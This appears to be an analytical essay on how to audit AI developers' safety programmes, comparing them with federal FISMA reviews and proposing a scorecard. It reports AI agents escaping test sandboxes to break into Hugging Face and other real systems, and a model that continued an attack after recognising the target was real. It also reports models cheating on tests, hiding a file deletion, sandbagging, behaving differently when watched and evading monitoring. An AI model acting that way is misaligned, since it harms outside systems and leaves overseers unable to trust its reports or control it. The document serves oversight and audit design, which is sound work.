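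The point about authority is stronger. Midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an agency head can't call off part of a FISMA evaluation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

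The terms of access have also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted the review, but it was based only on the company's internal report. For the November assessment, METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. That right mattered because readers might otherwise have assumed that the published evidence was METR's whole case.

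A critical finding from such a reviewer is easier to trust than a favourable one. METR had something to lose by criticising Anthropic, so its criticisms are unlikely to be exaggerated. If METR had found nothing wrong, readers would have had to wonder about the check Anthropic dropped and the requests it could refuse. Anthropic also volunteered for the review, whereas a developer with more to hide could decline or invite a reviewer who asks less. An IG's legal right of access is most useful at agencies that would never have invited a review.

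A legal right to records doesn't guarantee that an auditor will get them. Agencies withheld records that GAO needed to review DOGE's access to their systems, but GAO could report this to Congress. A developer that turns down a voluntary review hasn't broken any rule, so the reviewer may have nothing to report.

### Who is qualified, and who pays them

METR's project took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and covered one question at one company. If each of the ten subjects in the Illinois framework took as long, a full audit would take more than five person-years. Auditing the six companies that signed the White House accord would then take over 30 person-years every year, not counting developers elsewhere.

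Auditors who are not AI researchers can do some of that work. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Tests of the models themselves need scarce AI safety specialists, and the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Reviews of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and incident response, mostly need skills that computer security auditors already have. Reviews of governance, such as who can stop a release, can use established methods. The accounting firms that do FISMA work could probably start on the last two soon, and specialists could join them to test the models.

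The specialists are harder to find because the companies under review want to hire them too. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accounting firm would have to worry about ties like these in an ordinary financial audit. Banning all such ties in so small a field might leave nobody to do the work, but auditors could at least wait a year before joining a company they have reviewed.

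Expertise can't fully make up for the lack of agreed methods. Ajeya Cotra's earlier essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) warns that talk of auditing is getting ahead of the science, because companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor can cleanly confirm or refute. This is a good reason to publish the evidence wherever possible, so that other researchers can dispute an auditor's judgement. It is less of a reason to delay audits altogether, because an auditor can notice a miscounted survey answer without a settled science of AI risk.

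For now, developers choose the evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. These criteria are sensible, but operational independence is difficult to achieve in full, since no evaluator can study a company's unpublished data without the company's cooperation. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models for the project, mainly for analysing data. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a fee, though an auditor would do better to pay for its own tools.

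Whether an auditor may also sell evaluations to a developer depends on how the developer uses them. The auditor can run tests as part of an audit. But if it sells the developer the tests used to clear a model for release, and later audits the safety programme, it will be judging its own work. For a similar reason, US law since 2002 has barred an accounting firm from running a listed company's internal audit while also auditing its accounts.

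The problem can arise even without payment. When METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from its earlier model, some of the new evidence it relied on came from METR's own tests. Those tests were probably better evidence than the staff survey, but if they had a flaw, METR was not the best organisation to find it.

While there are so few evaluators, a strict rule barring them from auditing any developer whose models they have tested could exclude the most qualified auditors. A biosecurity group that tested a developer's models before release, for example, would have to stay out of the audit even if nobody else knew as much about biological risks. One compromise would let a firm sell evaluations to one developer and audit another, though it would then be auditing its customer's competitor.

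## What a yearly review of an AI developer would measure

An auditor with good access and some independence still has to decide what to test and how to turn the results into a rating. Under FISMA, OMB and CIGIE make these decisions for every IG. There is no agreed standard for AI developers, so the scorecard below is only an illustration, with five made-up metrics and an invented developer.

### Five metrics for a safety programme

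| Metric | Document evidence | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A list of tests, the score at which each ability counts as dangerous, and results for every model | The auditor reruns a sample of the tests with safeguards off and gets similar results |
| Misuse safeguards | A policy on which requests to refuse, and records of changes to the filters | Specialists try to get past the filters with requests that the developer has not seen |
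| Security of model weights | A list of people with access, and signed reviews of that list | A red team tries to copy a dummy file from the place where the weights are stored |
| Isolation of test environments | A network diagram, and a contract that requires the testing firm to block internet access | The auditor tries to reach the internet from inside the environments |
| Incident response | A plan that names who can stop a test, and reports on past incidents | The auditor stages an incident and times how long staff take to stop it |

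Test results also need checking, because models can pass by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and examined 1,518 records of their attempts. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 37.1 percent of the passes involved it, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. An auditor who relied on the pass rate alone would have overestimated what the models could do.

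### When models left their test environments

Isolation belongs among the five metrics because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that it had failed during hacking tests. Developers often run these tests with some safeguards off to find out the most a model can do, which is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

OpenAI had designed its test environments to give each run its own sealed-off container, according to its technical report. Runs that needed extra software could get it from an internal download service instead of the public internet. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) used flaws in that service to get online, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research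 model that the company did not intend to release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the download service; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing two days later |
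| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–21 | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in, tell Hugging Face and disclose its role |

OpenAI had its first sign of trouble nearly eight weeks before the alert that led it to discover the break-in. Its monitoring worked on June 27, and the responders found the right cause, but the test continued. The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. An auditor who only confirmed that OpenAI had monitoring tools and staff on call would have missed both problems, but a staged incident might have exposed them.

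OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environments. Neither firm had noticed, and neither had the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach.

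The search also missed some runs. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. It went unnoticed for about seven months, partly because Anthropic's list of runs with internet access was incomplete, much like an agency inventory that leaves out some of its systems.

An auditor who read transcripts at random would probably have missed the first three incidents too. With 6 bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 4 percent chance of including one. To have a 50 percent chance, the auditor would have to read more than 15,000 transcripts. An auditor who tried to open an outside website from inside the misconfigured environments would have found the fault almost immediately.

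The same quick check would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because its agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. To find flaws like these, an auditor needs skilled attackers, human or AI, to spend time trying to escape.

Meta disclosed its incident on August 5. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. Huo (2026), reporting for NPR, called Meta's statement brief and vague. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) then questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring, and how it decides to relax safeguards for a test. An auditor could ask about all three before an incident occurs.

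Anthropic and Meta relied on the same supplier, just as many federal systems can depend on one data centre's firewall. If each developer's auditor accepts the supplier's assurances, a single mistake can produce the same false score at several companies. The auditor should also test the supplier's environments.

Some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access. For such tests, the isolation metric has to cover what the model can do once it is online.

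### Scoring the invented developer

Suppose the hypothetical developer's contract with a testing firm requires offline environments, and both companies believe the environments are offline. The auditor scores each metric from 1 to 5, as an inspector general does, but gives a 1 to any control that fails its test outright, however good its documentation is.

| Metric | Score from documents alone | Score after testing |
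|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 4 | 4 |
| Misuse safeguards | 4 | 4 |
| Security of model weights | 4 | 4 |
| Isolation of test environments | 4 | 1 |
| Incident response | 3 | 3 |
| **Most frequent score** | **4** | **4** |
| **Average** | **3.8** | **3.2** |
| **Lowest score** | **3** | **1** |

The auditor has found that models can reach the internet during hacking tests, but the most frequent score is still 4, which OMB would normally treat as effective. The average drops by 0.6, which looks minor, and only the lowest score makes the failure obvious. An auditor with an IG's discretion could still give a favourable rating.

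Averaging would also let the developer offset the failure with higher scores elsewhere. If it raised its first three scores from 4 to 5, the average would return to 3.8 and the most frequent score would rise to 5, even though the internet connection was still open.

But the lowest score is a poor overall rating. A developer that failed all five tests would get the same 1 as this one, and neither would get credit for other improvements until it fixed its worst control. A single mistaken or harsh score, like OPM's level 1 for its software inventory, would also decide the result.

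Reviewers would do better to publish all five scores and withhold a favourable rating if the developer fails a test of any control that protects outsiders from serious harm. Someone other than the developer would have to list those controls in advance. Isolation belongs on the list for any model that can break into computers. So does the security of the weights, because a developer can't take back a stolen copy.

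### Auditing a company against its own promises

A FISMA auditor can look up what a control should do in NIST's catalogue. AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). State law doesn't supply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. An auditor may then have little to check against except the company's own promises.

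OpenAI, for example, aims to alert its security team within 30 minutes of abnormal behaviour by its most capable unreleased models, according to 杨 in *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*. An auditor could stage abnormal behaviour and time the alert, but no outside standard defines how fast is fast enough. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it, so an alert after 30 minutes might have come too late for some of them.

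杨 reports that Irregular is now helping to draft new testing standards. Its staff have useful experience of how test environments fail, but the firm also has an interest in standards that its own products can easily meet. NIST doesn't have this conflict of interest, because it has no product to sell to the agencies that follow its catalogue.

The lack of standards matters more for some metrics than for others. Most people would agree that an offline test environment should have no route to the internet. It is much harder to agree on how many attempts a misuse filter should withstand, or how good a model has to be at biology before it counts as dangerous.

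### Models that recognise a test

A model, unlike a firewall, may behave differently when an auditor is testing it. In August 2026, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported on an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that when the person asking appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

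The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, and newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field doesn't know how to solve this.

A failed safety test is strong evidence that a model can behave badly, but a pass is weaker evidence that it won't, because the model may be more careful with people who seem to be testers than with ordinary users.

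Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite confusion, in which models had reached real systems but mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and continued the attack anyway. Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real, but again concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, but the cases suggest that an auditor should record what a model wrote about its situation as well as what it did.

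A model might also do badly on purpose to stay below a danger threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability scores can be too low because of sandbagging or too high because of the kind of cheating that Kouremetis found.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Steinhardt was not convinced that random samples of real use would help auditors anticipate new problems.

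Reviewers can still use samples to measure problems that already exist. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2 percent of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2 percent it evaded monitoring. Staged tests can't show how often these problems occur in real work. But Steinhardt's objection is decisive when the problem is a model helping with biological weapons, because nobody should wait for a real user to expose it.

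A model's ability to recognize a test is less of a problem for the other three metrics. An auditor can probe a network, try to copy a dummy file or time an emergency response without relying on a model's answers. A pass on one of these tests is therefore more reliable than a pass on a capability evaluation or a test of a model's refusals.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how hard an auditor has looked. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

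| Level | Typical length | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
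| 3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more auditing, but the paper states plainly how much the cheaper audits miss.

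A level 1 audit would probably have missed Anthropic's open connection. At that level the auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and Anthropic would have said in good faith that its environments were offline. A level 2 auditor collects direct evidence over several months and could have found the connection if the sample had included Irregular's environments.

FISMA evaluations seem to fall between these two levels, because IGs test some controls themselves but only on a few systems. A rating based on tests of one system now looks the same as one based on tests of 20, so Congress would find an "effective" rating easier to interpret if the IG also had to state a level of assurance.

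A level 2 audit would cost at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois act, so the penalty alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a level 2 audit if a cheaper one would meet the law's requirements.

### How often to look

Developers replace their models too quickly for a yearly review to keep up. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between November 10 and 18, 2026. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the tracker dates GPT-6.2 Sol to November 17. OPM's auditors spent about nine months on their FY 2025 fieldwork, long enough for an AI developer to replace the model its auditor started with.

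A yearly review is frequent enough for the parts of a safety programme that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how the company vets people with access to the model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing these once or twice a year, adding reviews after releases and incidents, and using automated monitoring for the parts that change fastest.

Reviews at each release would catch new abilities and weak safeguards before the public gets the model, but they can delay a launch. At the level 1 prices above, separate reviews of the three Google models from that nine-day period would also cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, although one review could cover several similar models.

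The developer also has to cooperate. In September the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before releasing it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A review at release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release that model.

Reviews after an incident can take little staff time. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or check the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users'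 intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. The main drawback is that these reviews start only after harm has occurred and someone has noticed it, so Anthropic's January incident would not have triggered one until August.

Continuous monitoring could reveal an unexpected internet connection within minutes. Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits with continuous access would cost several million dollars a year. Staff also have to decide what to measure, as the State Department did with iPost, and act on the results. OpenAI got an alert on June 27 but let the test continue.

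Unannounced sample tests give a developer no time to prepare. An AI auditor with the same right that Homeland Security has over agencies' systems could pick a test environment in use that day and try to break out of it. It could also send requests to a model from an ordinary customer account, which would give the model fewer clues that it was being tested. However, outsiders would need standing access to sensitive systems, which is a security risk, and staff would have to deal with interruptions and false alarms. A small sample would also miss rare failures.

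A sensible schedule for the five metrics would include a yearly review of weight security and incident response, with at least one unannounced drill. The auditor would test capabilities and safeguards for each major model, including those that only staff use. An automated check, which would cost very little, should confirm that an environment is offline whenever someone sets it up or changes it.

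The rating should also expire when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, but they note that nobody has agreed on how much a model has to change before it needs another review.

### What a public tracker can add

The Gray Swan tracker measures outcomes, meaning what models do when someone tests them. It launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

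The table shows seven of the 20 models on this benchmark. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
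| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. The same team ran the same scenarios on every model, so readers can compare developers.

It is harder to know why OpenAI's models did so well. A few months earlier, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. OpenAI says it accelerated its alignment training after the incident, so the newer models may really cheat less. They may also be better at recognising tests, and the scores aren't enough to tell which explains the results.

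The tracker also covers models rather than companies, so an auditor can't tell from a low cheating rate whether the developer protects its weights or who has the authority to stop a dangerous test. Because Gray Swan reports on model releases, an unreleased research model would not appear in the tracker.

A low success rate per attempt can look more reassuring than it should. In Gray Swan's tests, 2.9 percent of single attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons succeeded. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a person who made 24 of them would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may block the account before the 24th, but the success rate per attempt doesn't show whether the developer would do so.

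### Can developers game the scorecard?

Once developers know the metrics, they may learn to score well without becoming safer. FISMA's history gives good reason to worry about this. At the State Department, a computer's risk score could improve because scans had stopped reaching it.

The AI model itself can also game a test. Many of the OpenAI agents already had the answer they needed when they attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they had read about the test online and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's version did not include. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and spelled out the consequences, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but for four of the 22 models, an instruction increased cheating in some cases.

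To make gaming harder, the review should use tests on which faking a good result is more difficult than fixing the control. For example, a developer can write an impressive isolation policy without changing any network settings, but it would have to isolate its environments properly to withstand unannounced attempts to escape from randomly chosen ones. Giving up on fixed metrics would make auditors rely more on their own judgement, which has already made inspector-general ratings inconsistent.

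Auditors can also keep some questions secret, as Gray Swan does. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train models on audit questions, and suggest that auditors add marker data that would later reveal whether a company had trained on them. They also want auditors to choose their own methods and to write down what counts as a pass before seeing the results.

Secret questions make it harder for outsiders to check the auditor's work, and new questions each year make scores harder to compare over time. OMB's split between core and supplemental questions suggests a compromise in which every developer takes a small public set of tests that stays the same and a secret set that changes every year. If a developer's score rose on the public tests but not on the secret ones, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the developer had prepared for the public tests without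 improving its safety.
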